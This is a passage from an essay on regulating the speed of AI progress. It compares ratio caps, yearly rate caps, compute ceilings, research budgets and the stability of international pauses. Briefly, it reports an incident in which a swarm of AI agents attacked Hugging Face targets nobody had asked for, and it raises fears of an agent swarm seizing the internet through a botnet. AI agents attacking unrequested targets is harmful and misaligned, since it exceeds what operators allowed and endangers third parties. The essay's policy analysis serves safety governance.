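Someone also has to decide when to move a fixed reference, and the timing determines how fast AI can progress. If a regulator reset the reference every January to Larch's best model at the time, a fourfold limit would in effect be a rate cap, letting Larch grow by 4× a year however many models it trained.

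### Labs stepping over one another

When there is more than one lab, a rule has to specify whose earlier model counts as the baseline. The world's best model may seem the natural choice, because a model no stronger than existing ones adds little new danger.

Suppose a second invented lab, Alder, releases a model every July, while Larch releases one every January. Each new model may reach up to four times the level of the world's best. Larch starts at 100, Alder releases a model at 400 in July, and Larch releases one at 1,600 the following January. Each lab has released one model a year and obeyed the fourfold cap, but the frontier has grown 16× in a year. With four labs releasing at even intervals, it could grow 256× a year. Requiring each lab to wait a year between its own models wouldn't change these figures, because each already does.

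As before, this illustrates what the rule permits. If neither lab could manage more than 9× a year, the frontier would grow at 9× a year. Each release would be three times as strong as the rival's last one, so the cap would never apply. A single lab releasing once a year would have to slow to 4× a year.

Measuring each step from the world's best model also weakens the safety argument for small steps. Larch's 1,600 model is 16 times as strong as the last model Larch built and tested. Larch may know little about how Alder's 400 model behaved or which safeguards worked on it, unless Alder shares its results.

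Using each lab's own last model as the baseline solves both problems. In the example, both labs and the frontier would grow at 4× a year. But a lab that fell behind could never catch up with a rival that took every permitted step, and a new company would have no earlier model to measure from. If the rule let newcomers measure from the world's best model, an established lab might set up a new company to use that baseline.

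### The fixed costs of a generation

Supporters of ratio caps can reply that each generation takes time and effort, because a lab has to prepare data, schedule time on its chips, train the model and check that it works. *Will AI R and D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* treats the time needed to train each generation, possibly months, as one of two major obstacles to runaway progress by AI systems that improve AI software. The other is a fixed supply of computing power for experiments. According to the paper, both are likely to slow progress, but if a software intelligence explosion did occur, the first systems able to fully automate AI development could create dramatically more advanced ones within months.

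If each generation does have a fixed minimum time, a cap on the gain per generation would also limit growth over time, and a regulator could slow a lab by lowering the cap. With a minimum of 30 days per generation, a 1,000-fold gain would take at least 150 days under a cap of 4×, 300 days under a cap of 2× and six years under a cap of 1.1×.

A lower cap slows a lab down only if each step carries a fixed delay, however small the step. If halving the OOMs in a step also halves the delay, then (ln r)/d is the same for every r, and 73 small steps take no longer than 5 large ones. Training time behaves partly like this, since going from one checkpoint to a slightly better one takes only a little more training. Preparing a new run from scratch or observing a model's behavior over several weeks is harder to shorten for a smaller step.

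Labs also have an incentive to cut these costs, and better AI may help them do so. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that the work behind a new model was done before that model could help with research, so progress should be faster once it can. If a regulator relies on the natural length of a generation to slow progress, the limit may become less effective just as AI begins to do more of the research.

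### Reliable tests without slower progress

Other supporters may say that the arithmetic is irrelevant, because they want every model to pass a sound test and don't mind how soon the next one comes. Some statements about pacing come close to this view. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", but that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so.

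An unlimited number of steps does not by itself defeat this purpose. The argument for testing with a margin holds whether steps come every year or every week, provided that the lab finishes each test and acts on the result before taking the next step.

Meeting that condition may become harder as models improve. annawang notes that more capable models are starting to show problems that short tests can miss, such as those involving swarms of agents, long tasks or memory, and suggests that the testing period may have to grow. If a sound test took 60 days and the lab had to wait for the result, a fourfold cap on each step would permit an increase of at most about 4,600× a year. That yearly limit would be a by-product of the testing time, so most of it would disappear if automation cut the test to two days without making it less reliable. People who cared only about the test would have no reason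 to object.

People who worry about speed itself would object that a test of one model, however good, doesn't give workers or legislatures more time to adapt. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* argues that faster progress, whatever its cause, may call for extra safety measures because the risks of weapons development, cyberattacks and job losses would all increase.

Amodei wants more time as well as better tests. In the same essay, he estimates that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used it for alignment research. He also asks companies in democratic countries to agree to limit the rate of unchecked progress. His later outline for legislation, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), lists three separate items: testing and auditing, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier.

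The AI Futures Project defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a specified capability level are developed. A ratio cap alone isn't pacing by that definition, because it doesn't guarantee that any level will arrive later. Writing for the same group, Lifland (2026) says in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI.

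If each step is capped at a fourfold gain, a 1,000-fold gain takes five steps. Each step would have to take a lab at least 146 days, about ten times Anthropic's present wait, to guarantee that the full gain took at least two years. Guaranteeing at least ten years would require at least two years per step.

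## The case for limiting growth per year

A rate cap limits growth per year regardless of how many models a developer releases. Under a cap of 10× a year, Larch could go from 100 to 1,000 in a year, whether it released twelve monthly models or one at the end. Larch therefore couldn't get around the cap by releasing models more often, as it could with a ratio cap.

The cap also sets the earliest date at which any given level of effective compute could be reached. A 1,000-fold gain takes at least three years at 10× a year, and at least 15 years at 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. If the cap holds, people who have to prepare for that gain know the minimum time they have.

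If a rate cap sets the same limit for every lab on a given date, labs can't get around it by taking turns exceeding one another's models. Suppose the limit for all models is 100 today and 158 in a year. If one lab trains a model at 158 next year, the limit for other labs doesn't rise. A lab that is behind can catch up because it may train any model up to the common limit, and a new company doesn't need an earlier model to determine its limit.

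### What takes calendar time

The main argument for a rate cap is that protecting against AI's dangers takes time, and more models don't speed it up. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo give the examples of new economic policies and legal rules, which take time to implement, and technical remedies such as AI safety research or vaccines. Some information also comes only with time, since a technology's side effects can take years to appear.

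In July 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the benefit of meeting weaker versions of AI first depends on how fast AI improves. If AI made five years of progress in one, society could skip the smaller failures that would otherwise lead to regulation. Ord also warned that AI may speed up programming and capabilities research more than alignment or governance. If it sped up safety research and lawmaking just as much, protections could keep up with any rate of growth, and there would be little reason to limit growth per year.

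In September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The worry is that AI's capabilities are growing faster than researchers can correct its behaviour, and slowing that growth would give researchers a chance to catch up.

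Amodei thinks the same slowdown would have achieved little in 2023. Models then could barely act as agents or deceive anyone, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models. If this is right, a year of delay is more useful now than in 2023, and a rate cap should be tightest when models are informative but not yet too dangerous to study.

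Extra time helps only if researchers turn it into protection, and nobody has measured how fast they can. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) works through a scenario, based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, in which a lab that puts all its compute into safety research halves the danger every 2.9 months and needs about 17 months to make its final model acceptable. If the research were half as productive, the same protection would take almost three years. A regulator choosing a yearly limit from first principles would need to know which rate is closer to the truth.

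Some critics think slowing down is not enough. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In his analogy, slowing to 50 km/h doesn't avert the danger, so the driver has to stop. A constant cap on the growth rate does eventually allow any level of effective compute, so its supporters have to believe that the dangers will become easier to see in the time they gain.

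### From a warning sign to a limit

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, called for "AI development speed limits" in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023. He worried that AI able to do all the research work of a leading lab might make software progress ten times as fast, though he stressed that nobody knew. Training efficiency had been improving by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, so ten times that pace would be 4 orders of magnitude a year. He compared this to going from GPT-2 to almost GPT-4 in a year, but starting from AI that already matched the best researchers.

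Davidson had no strong view on what the limit should be. He wanted each lab to state how fast it could safely progress with its current protections, and to let others criticise the answer. The limit could rise as the protections improved, but he thought no lab was then ready for tenfold progress.

He also wanted an outside body to approve the riskiest decisions, partly because rivals can't easily see each other's software progress. A lab can estimate how many chips a competitor will have, but not how good its algorithms are, so it may rush because it suspects the competitor is about to surge ahead. If an outside body enforced a speed limit on both labs, they would no longer have that reason to rush.

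Davidson's talk also included a warning sign based on speed. If a lab made three years' worth of software progress, at the 2020–2023 rate, in less than 18 months, it should pause unless it had the right protections in place. Anthropic's current policy has a similar threshold and gives the example of growth rising from 9× to 81× a year.

Davidson's warning sign would appear sooner than Anthropic's because it covers only software. In Anthropic's example, compute and efficiency each grow 3× a year. If only efficiency growth doubled in pace, efficiency would grow 9× a year and the total would grow 27×, well short of the 81× needed for Anthropic's warning sign.

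Anthropic measures the earlier pace over at least three model generations, and counts a doubling of that pace only if the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't count by itself, since it may not double progress.

Once Anthropic crosses the threshold, it plans to log all critical development activity, attempt unusually ambitious security projects, assess its models' alignment systematically and have an outside expert review its risk report. It recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to stop top-tier states from stealing a model, and controls that bind even a company's chief executive. All these measures together would still allow a lab to grow 81× a year or faster.

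A regulator could turn the threshold into a cap by forbidding growth above the pace that labs reached before automation, which would be 9× a year in Anthropic's example. The cap would slow progress only once AI began to speed up its own development. METR's finding that AI help had nearly doubled the pace of improvement at Anthropic suggests that the cap would already slow progress.

In 2026, Ord favoured a moratorium on superintelligence that would last until society found a compelling reason to lift it. He wasn't sure where to draw the line, and his options were a ceiling on capability, a speed limit on annual capability gains, and limits on the computation or text that AI systems may process when they do AI research. He didn't give a number for any of them. Amodei didn't give a number either, and his "speed limit" of November 2026 is a waiting period rather than a limit on growth.

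Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry set the annual limit, and points out that Amodei proposed slowing a race that his own company was winning. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to Amodei's plan, which may reassure some people and worry others. A limit based on each lab's own level would preserve the leader's advantage, while a common limit would make the leader wait.

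### A target of 0.2 OOMs a year

The most precise proposal for a rate cap is *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (2023), which called on humanity to keep the growth of training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year from 2020 to 2050. That is 58 percent a year, or a doubling every 18 months and a hundredfold increase every decade. The proposal takes its number from a suggestion by the researcher Jaime Sevilla and its format from the Paris climate agreement, whose 2°C target gave countries a common goal before they agreed on policies to reach it.

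The target starts from a level of 10^24 FLOP in 2022, so the limit in year Y is

log10(limit) = 24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022)

The target reaches 10^25 FLOP in 2027 and 10^26 in 2032. GPT-4 used an estimated 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 10^25.45, which the target reaches in early 2029, six years after OpenAI released the model. The author accepted that the target would in effect ban models larger than GPT-4 until then, but argued that little would be lost, because the economy needs 5 to 10 years to adapt to a shock on the scale of ChatGPT.

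The proposed measure is close to effective compute, and it includes the operations that went into any older model that a new one builds on. One reader suggested limiting the average gain on a set of benchmarks instead, but then noticed that developers could move into kinds of task the set didn't cover. Another suggestion was to limit training compute directly and use the benchmarks to adjust the limit.

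Growth has been far above the target. In 2023, the author put it at 0.5 orders of magnitude (about 3.2×) a year, and Davidson cited an estimate of 4×. Epoch AI's more recent figure is 5×. These estimates cover different models and periods, so they don't show that growth sped up.

If efficiency kept improving at recent rates, a lab would exceed this target even if it held its training compute constant. With efficiency gains of 10× a year, Epoch AI's best guess, a lab would have to cut the computation in its largest run by 84 percent every year to hold total growth to 1.58× a year. At 2× a year, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, the cut would be 21 percent. The target is therefore much stricter than it seems when compared only with the growth of training compute, and labs that obeyed it would build up a lot of stored compute.

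### What happens to unused growth

A rate cap can treat a lab that grows more slowly than the limit in two ways. An anchored path fixes the limit for every future date at the start, at g^t times the original level after t years, where g is the growth allowed per year. The 0.2 OOMs target has this form. A trailing limit instead compares each new model with the lab's best model a set time earlier, for example one year:

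E(t) ≤ g × E(t − 1)

Suppose g is 10 and Larch, starting at 100, trains no better model for two years. Under the anchored path, the limit has risen to 10,000, so Larch may jump 100× in a single step. Under the trailing limit, Larch may go only to 1,000, because its best model a year earlier was at 100. The table adds a third version, which spreads the same yearly growth over monthly limits of 1.21×.

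| | Anchored path | Trailing year | Trailing month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit after two idle years | 10,000 | 1,000 | 121 |
| Largest single jump at that point | 100× | 10× | 1.21× |
| Limit one year later, if Larch grows as fast as it may | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,210 |

Letting developers save up unused growth weakens the case for a yearly cap. After two years without a stronger model, a developer could release one 100 times as strong all at once. Legislators and safety researchers would have had time to prepare, but no stronger models to learn from. Measuring growth over the trailing year makes the jump smaller, but it can still be sudden. Larch could use its whole 10× in one day, which is worth about 1.2 standard deviations of ability by Redwood Research's central estimate.

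Shortening the period to a month makes large jumps impossible, but it favours labs that release often. A lab that releases a new model every six months could improve it by only 1.21× each time, while a lab that releases monthly could reach 3.2× over the same six months. The first lab would probably start registering monthly checkpoints to keep up.

Another drawback of trailing limits is that unused growth expires. If Larch stops for a year to fix a fault, it falls permanently behind a rival that kept growing, so it has a reason to train its next model before it is ready. Under an anchored path, a lab can pause without losing that growth. A regulator could compromise by letting labs carry over a few months of unused growth.

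### The date from which growth counts

The choice of starting date can reward delay. If the limit starts from the best model in existence when governments sign an agreement, everyone who wants a looser limit has a reason to prolong the talks. One year of delay multiplies the limit on every later date by

a / g

where a is the actual growth per year without an agreement. At the 2023 estimate of 0.5 OOMs and a permitted 0.2, a year of delay would double the limit for good, which is worth 18 months of permitted growth. At 5× a year, it would raise the limit 3.2-fold, worth two and a half years.

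The 0.2 OOMs target uses 1 January 2022, a date already in the past, to remove this incentive. But a past date can make the limit much harder to accept. One reader objected that every lab without its own GPT-4 would have to agree to second-class status until 2029. Someone replied that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons let existing nuclear states keep theirs. The objector answered that those states could threaten the others, while GPT-4 gave OpenAI no such power.

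The further back the starting point is, the worse this problem gets. If training compute had grown 5× a year for three and a half years after GPT-4, the largest model would have used about 280 times as much compute as GPT-4. The 2022 starting point would not allow another model of that size until 2041, even before counting better algorithms. Governments could instead use the day talks open as the starting point. Nobody would then gain by prolonging the talks, although labs that expected them would have a reason to train a large model beforehand.

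### Whether slower compute growth slows capability

A rate cap on compute is easier to check than one on effective compute, but it works only if less compute means slower progress. The best evidence on this question concerns time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes people, that the system completes half the time. METR found that time horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute also grew exponentially.

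Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model to find out what would happen if compute slowed. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that labs find better algorithms by running experiments, which take compute as well. In the long run this gives

growth of time horizon = k × (growth of training compute + w × growth of experimental compute)

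where k measures how strongly the horizon responds to training compute and w how strongly algorithms respond to experiments. All growth here is logarithmic, like OOMs per year. If both kinds of compute grow half as fast, so does the horizon, and its doubling time goes from 7 months to 14. A 1,000-fold increase in task length would take almost 12 years instead of 6.

To test part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members used nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. If k is constant, the time horizon should rise by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute. Once each model family and benchmark had its own starting level, a single value of k for both families explained about 91 percent of the remaining variation. Correcting for how efficiently the models had used their compute raised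 this to 95 percent. At the estimated k of 0.45, ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long.

Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this decisive, because it comes from only two families and the gains level off somewhat for the largest models. They then applied the relationship to OpenAI's own projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80 percent of the time would arrive seven years later than under the simple trend.

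The model also shows why a cap on training runs alone would be weak. Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate of 0.95 for w, so experiments matter almost as much as training. If training compute grew half as fast but experimental compute kept its pace, the equation implies that the horizon would grow only about 26 percent more slowly. A lab could reduce that effect further by using its idle training chips for experiments.

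The largest doubt is about the model's assumption that a shortage of compute, not of labour, limits progress in algorithms. This assumption rules out runaway improvement from software alone. If the model also includes human researchers, halving compute growth still slows the horizon's growth by 45 percent, instead of 50. But that calculation assumes staff growth of 1.6× a year, and a lab with AI researchers could add labour far faster. The data also end before the acceleration that Amodei described in 2026. There is good evidence that slower compute growth would have slowed past progress, but much weaker evidence that it would slow a lab whose AI systems do most of the research. A cap on effective compute would cover the software gains too, if regulators could measure them.

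### Adjusting the limit as people learn

One reader of the 0.2 OOMs proposal asked why the limit should rise by a fixed percentage, since climate targets don't allow a fixed amount of warming per decade. The reader preferred a moratorium until researchers understood AI better. One answer, from Koh and Sanguanmoo, is a limit that depends on both the date and what people have learned.

In their model, a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and can't reverse the decision. The technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which at first. The firm and the regulator learn more as the technology grows and as time passes. The firm may know more than the regulator. It also has different interests, because it bears too little of the harm if the technology is bad or takes too much of the gain if it is good.

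An adaptive speed limit sets a maximum level for each date and changes it as the regulator learns. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, in their model, the right adaptive limit guarantees society at least as much in the worst case as any other rule, including taxes. This holds whatever the firm privately knows and however strongly its interests diverge from society's in those ways.

The proof starts with a firm that knows no more than the regulator. The regulator can then do no better than choose the whole path itself and set the speed limit to match. The firm gains more from the technology than society does, so if it goes more slowly than the limit, it must be because waiting may reveal a danger. Society also benefits from that caution, and the regulator has no reason to punish it.

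A second theorem shows that, with a finite number of technology levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that both gives the best guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it partway through. This matters for AI because a lab that expects the government to give in later may train larger models now to pressure it into doing so. Both theorems also hold if waiting gives people time to make a bad technology safe.

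The theorems support a limit that depends on the date, but not one that grows at a constant rate. The best limit might stay flat for years, which would amount to a pause, and then rise quickly after good news. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't calculate a numerical limit for AI, and their model has only one firm, so it leaves out the race between labs.

Their speed limit also allows saved-up growth, since a firm that stayed below the limit may later jump to it. Their model makes such jumps look safer than they probably are, because it assumes that what people know depends on the technology's current level and the date, but not on how long the technology has been at that level. Under this assumption, a lab that had just jumped 100× would know as much about its new AI system as a lab that had spent a year testing an equally strong one.

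## The case for ceilings and cumulative budgets

A rate cap delays every level of capability but rules out none. A cap of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, for example, allows a millionfold gain after 30 years. People who think that AI above some level should not exist until researchers can control it, however long that takes, need a ceiling, which is a level that no lab may pass. If the ceiling is below the effective compute at which models become dangerous, no permitted model reaches that point, regardless of how many steps labs take or how quickly they take them.

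A ceiling also avoids most problems of definition. It needs no baseline model and no rule about which checkpoints count as a generation, and labs can't raise it by taking turns.

Nobody knows D. A ceiling above it gives no protection, and one far below it gives up useful AI without making anyone safer. People who favour ceilings mostly accept that loss, because they think setting a ceiling too high could be an irreversible mistake.

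### Counting operations

Most ceilings and budgets count raw operations rather than effective compute. Operations are much easier to measure because their number depends only on how many chips a lab uses, how fast they run and for how long. An H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second. A regulator can therefore calculate before a run begins that a thousand H100s running at half speed will take about 23 days to perform 10^24 operations.

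*Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Aguirre (2025), bases a plan on this advantage. Software crosses borders and costs nothing to copy, whereas AI chips are scarce, expensive and very hard to make. The essay's chapter *How to not build AGI* compares the chips to enriched uranium. A regulator could also license each chip for a set number of operations, after which the chip would lock until it received new permission. Only a handful of large companies would have to cooperate, because so few design or make the chips.

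### Two ceilings a thousandfold apart

The most detailed proposal for a ceiling is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones and check how the chips are used. The ban would last until researchers had solved the central problems of alignment, which could take decades.

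Some existing models already exceed this ceiling. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times as much computation, and GPT-4 more than 20 times as much. People could keep using such models, but nobody could train another on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because a threshold set too high could be disastrous. They also expect better algorithms to make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP much more capable by the time a treaty takes effect.

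Aguirre's ceiling is a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP. It covers all the computation that goes into a model's output, so a lab that keeps training an old model must count the earlier operations too. If the largest training runs have kept growing 5× a year since GPT-4, they have already passed this level.

Aguirre adds a second cap, which limits a finished AI system to 10^20 operations per second. This cap does not limit how fast AI may improve. A system running at the cap would take about 116 days to perform 10^27 operations.

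The two proposals differ partly because their ceilings serve different purposes. Aguirre wants the caps to prevent runaway superintelligence, and doubts that they would stop human-level AI unless they were quite low. To stop human-level AI, Aguirre relies on strict legal liability and licensing. Scher and colleagues want to stop before any AI can automate AI research, so they have to rely more on their ceiling.

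### Limiting research as well as models

A ceiling on single training runs doesn't limit how much computation a lab uses for experiments, which produce better methods. A cumulative budget covers both training runs and experiments. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026), the blogger felipecalerof proposed a yearly cap on all the computation a company uses for research and development, including training. A progressive tax would apply just below the cap, and a company could earn a higher cap by showing that it could manage faster progress safely.

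felipecalerof favours caps for harms that jump once a threshold is crossed, such as loss of control over AI, and taxes for harms that grow gradually, such as disruption that society needs time to absorb. A tax also lets the most valuable research continue, although it restrains companies less as they become willing to pay more.

The proposal includes a separate ceiling on single training runs because a budget alone would let a company stop experimenting and put all its research computation into one run. That run could be about ten times the usual size, since the final run normally takes only about 10 percent of a company's research computation, according to an estimate that covers one lab in one year.

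A budget is harder to check than a ceiling on single runs, because research consists of thousands of smaller jobs. A company could label experiments as serving customers, or split itself into several firms, each with its own budget. felipecalerof suggests adding up the computation used by related companies, and comparing the research computation they report with their total minus what customers use. A budget per company also holds back only the leaders, so more followers would catch up with them.

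The AI Futures Project would limit the share of a company's computation that goes to making models more capable, rather than the amount. In its example, at least 70 percent must serve outside customers and at least 25 percent must go to safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability work. To stop companies from passing off ordinary research as safety work, the rule would make them publish the code and results of their safety research, with a few exceptions. A company that used its safety allocation to improve its models would then pay the full cost but share the benefit with its rivals. Companies would also have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outsiders, since either would let computation spent on customers help improve their models.

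Unlike a ceiling, a limit on the share of computation a lab can use for research allows more research as the lab's total computation grows. Suppose a lab that used half its computation to improve its models has to cut that to 5 percent, a tenfold reduction. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI's stock of computing power has been growing about 2.2× a year. At that rate, after just under three years, 5 percent of the lab's computation would equal the amount it used for research before the cut. To keep that amount flat, a regulator would have to keep lowering the share.

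### How a budget treats small steps

Splitting a large step into small ones gets a lab around a ratio cap, but under a budget it can be expensive. Suppose a lab trains each model from scratch, with r times as much computation as the last, and its methods don't change. If the final run takes C operations, a long series takes

C × (1 + 1/r + 1/r² + …) = C × r/(r − 1)

so the final run's share of the total is 1 − 1/r.

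| Computation compared with the previous model | Final run's share of the total | Total needed for a final run of 300 units |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 75% | 400 |
| 2× | 50% | 600 |
| 1.1× | 9% | 3,300 |

Suppose Larch has already built its 100-unit model, has a budget of 400 units and does no experiments. It can train a 300-unit model in one run. If it instead makes each model 1.1× the size of the last, it can train models of 110, 121 and 133 units, but doesn't have enough left for a fourth.

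This penalty disappears if each model continues training from the last. Going from 100 units to 300 takes 200 more, whether Larch registers one new model or a dozen checkpoints along the way. So the budget penalizes small steps only if a lab trains each model from scratch, as it usually must to change the network's design. Either way, with a budget of 400 units and 100 already in the old model, Larch can't build anything above 500 units.

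If the budget renews every year, that limit rises, but by a smaller percentage each year. By continuing one run, Larch could reach 500 units in the first year, 900 in the second and 1,300 in the third, which is growth of 5×, 1.8× and 1.4×. After ten years it would reach 4,100. Under a fixed yearly budget, raw computation grows by a fixed amount each year instead of exponentially, though better methods still multiply what that computation can achieve.

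### Better algorithms under a fixed ceiling

The same multiplication weakens any ceiling on raw computation. If efficiency improves 3× a year, the best model a lab can train under a fixed ceiling will have 3^5 = 243 times as much effective compute after five years. To hold effective compute constant, the coalition would have to lower its limit from 10^24 FLOP to about 4 × 10^21 over that period, which is below the level where the draft treaty begins monitoring.

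A rate of 3× a year is also a low estimate. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from 3× to 60×. The table also includes Epoch AI's best guess of 10×.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Growth under a fixed ceiling in five years | Time until a 10^22 run matches today's 10^24 run |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 243× | 4.2 years |
| 10× | 100,000× | 2 years |
| 60× | 780 million× | 1.1 years |

The last column matters more for enforcement. Eight H100 chips at half speed can perform 10^22 operations in about a month. After four years at the lowest rate, a single machine that the treaty doesn't monitor could train a model as good as any the treaty allows today.

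These figures probably overstate the erosion, because they all come from years when labs could experiment freely and train ever larger models. A ceiling would keep labs from reaching the sizes at which some innovations save the most computation. A cap on computation might also slow the discovery of new algorithms.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested that last possibility. Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two strong open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett used the paper that introduced it to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how much hardware the researchers used. Barnett then counted how many of the innovations would have fit under various caps.

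Even very strict caps, such as the computation used to train the 2019 model GPT-2 or a limit of eight H100 chips, would have allowed about half of the 36 innovations. Nine of the 36 took almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine. A researcher with a budget of 10^21 operations a month, one of Barnett's examples, could have run them 25 times in the first month.

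Barnett concludes that caps on computation alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Barnett's count leaves out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the innovations took more computation than was counted. It also leaves out post-training and the leading labs' unpublished methods. On the other hand, researchers with less computation would have used it more carefully. Barnett also counts every innovation equally, so the half that would have survived a cap may have produced much more or much less than half of the progress.

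The finding is hard to reconcile with the model of Whitfill and colleagues, in which algorithmic progress depends heavily on computation for experiments. Part of the difference may be that Barnett looked at the computation used for the first successful demonstration, while a lab also uses computation on ideas that fail. Among innovations that needed a non-trivial amount of computation, the amount also grew about 2.5× a year, and on that trend the median would reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028. Strict caps may therefore restrain future research more than they would have restrained past research.

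Scher and colleagues, who include Barnett, don't rely on this. Their treaty would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, and inspectors would enforce the ban through interviews and whistleblowers. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that any restraint lasting more than a few months probably requires some such restriction. It might be feasible while few people can advance the frontier, but restricting them would achieve far less once AI systems can do the research themselves.

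### Stored compute

The strongest objection to ceilings is that they allow a large jump when they end. Suppose a lab stays at a ceiling of 500 in effective compute for two years, while its chips and its methods each improve 3× a year. When the ceiling is lifted, the lab can train a model at 40,500, an increase of 81×. The ceiling would have prevented dangerous models from being built for two years, but it would also have made possible the largest single jump anyone has taken.

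A short pause may achieve little for the same reason. felipecalerof argues that time is most valuable in a critical window, when models are close enough to a danger for researchers to study it well. A pause that ends before this window opens does not lengthen it, and could even shorten it if the chips and methods stored up during the pause then produce a burst of progress.

The store also makes the ceiling harder to enforce while it lasts. Passing the limit gets cheaper every year, so more companies and countries become able to do it, and each would gain more by doing so.

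The fullest version of this objection is aimed at the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends a "Plan A". Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its publication in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They hold back software but let computing power grow. They raise a shared ceiling on capability until AI reaches the level of the best human experts, then pause.

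Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* considers what would happen if the agreement collapsed, in a scenario where total computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks after a collapse in 2033, and less than a day after one in 2040. Unused algorithms would accumulate too, because companies could discover methods that the agreement forbade them to use.

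How much this matters depends on what would have happened otherwise. Forethought points out that if an uncontrolled explosion is already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, making it faster adds little danger. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented the explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10 percent, the stored chips could make the danger much worse. The objection about stored compute is therefore weaker for the people most worried about AI, who are also the most likely to want a ceiling.

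### A pause that gets harder to keep

Stored compute can undermine an agreement before anyone breaks it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. The follower initially gets about 81 percent of its progress from the leader's ideas. Once the leader stops, the follower has fewer of those ideas left to draw on as it closes the gap, so catching up takes 12 months, not six.

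Now suppose both countries pause, but one might cheat. The gap in capability stays the same while chips keep accumulating. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months but research capacity doubles only every year, because of diminishing returns. A follower that starts cheating on the first day needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it starts after a year, it needs 8.6 months, and if it starts after two years, it needs 5.7 months.

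To respond in time, the leader has to discover the cheating before the follower catches up. The required rate of detection is inversely proportional to the number of months the follower needs, so inspectors have to be quicker as that time shrinks. Better inspection costs more, and neither country will pay more for it than it gains from the agreement. In Gan's example, the cost of adequate inspection reaches that limit at month 18.9 of the pause, when the follower needs 6.9 months to catch up. After that, the two countries would no longer choose to keep the agreement.

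| Change to the example | Last month in which both would keep the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

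Shared safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, and so more valuable to both sides. Each would then pay for more inspection and have less to gain by cheating. Plan A's final pause is meant to last five years, far longer than any of these figures.

The dates are only illustrations. Gan had no evidence to guide the choice of values that each country places on survival and control, and took the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgement. The assumed growth in computing power, 4× a year, is well above the 2.2× that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI, and Epoch AI expects growth to slow as larger projects take longer to build. Slower growth would give the countries more time. If racing carries a much higher risk of catastrophe, as in the scenario behind the model, the pause holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, restarting is so dangerous that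 the leader's threat to restart isn't believable.

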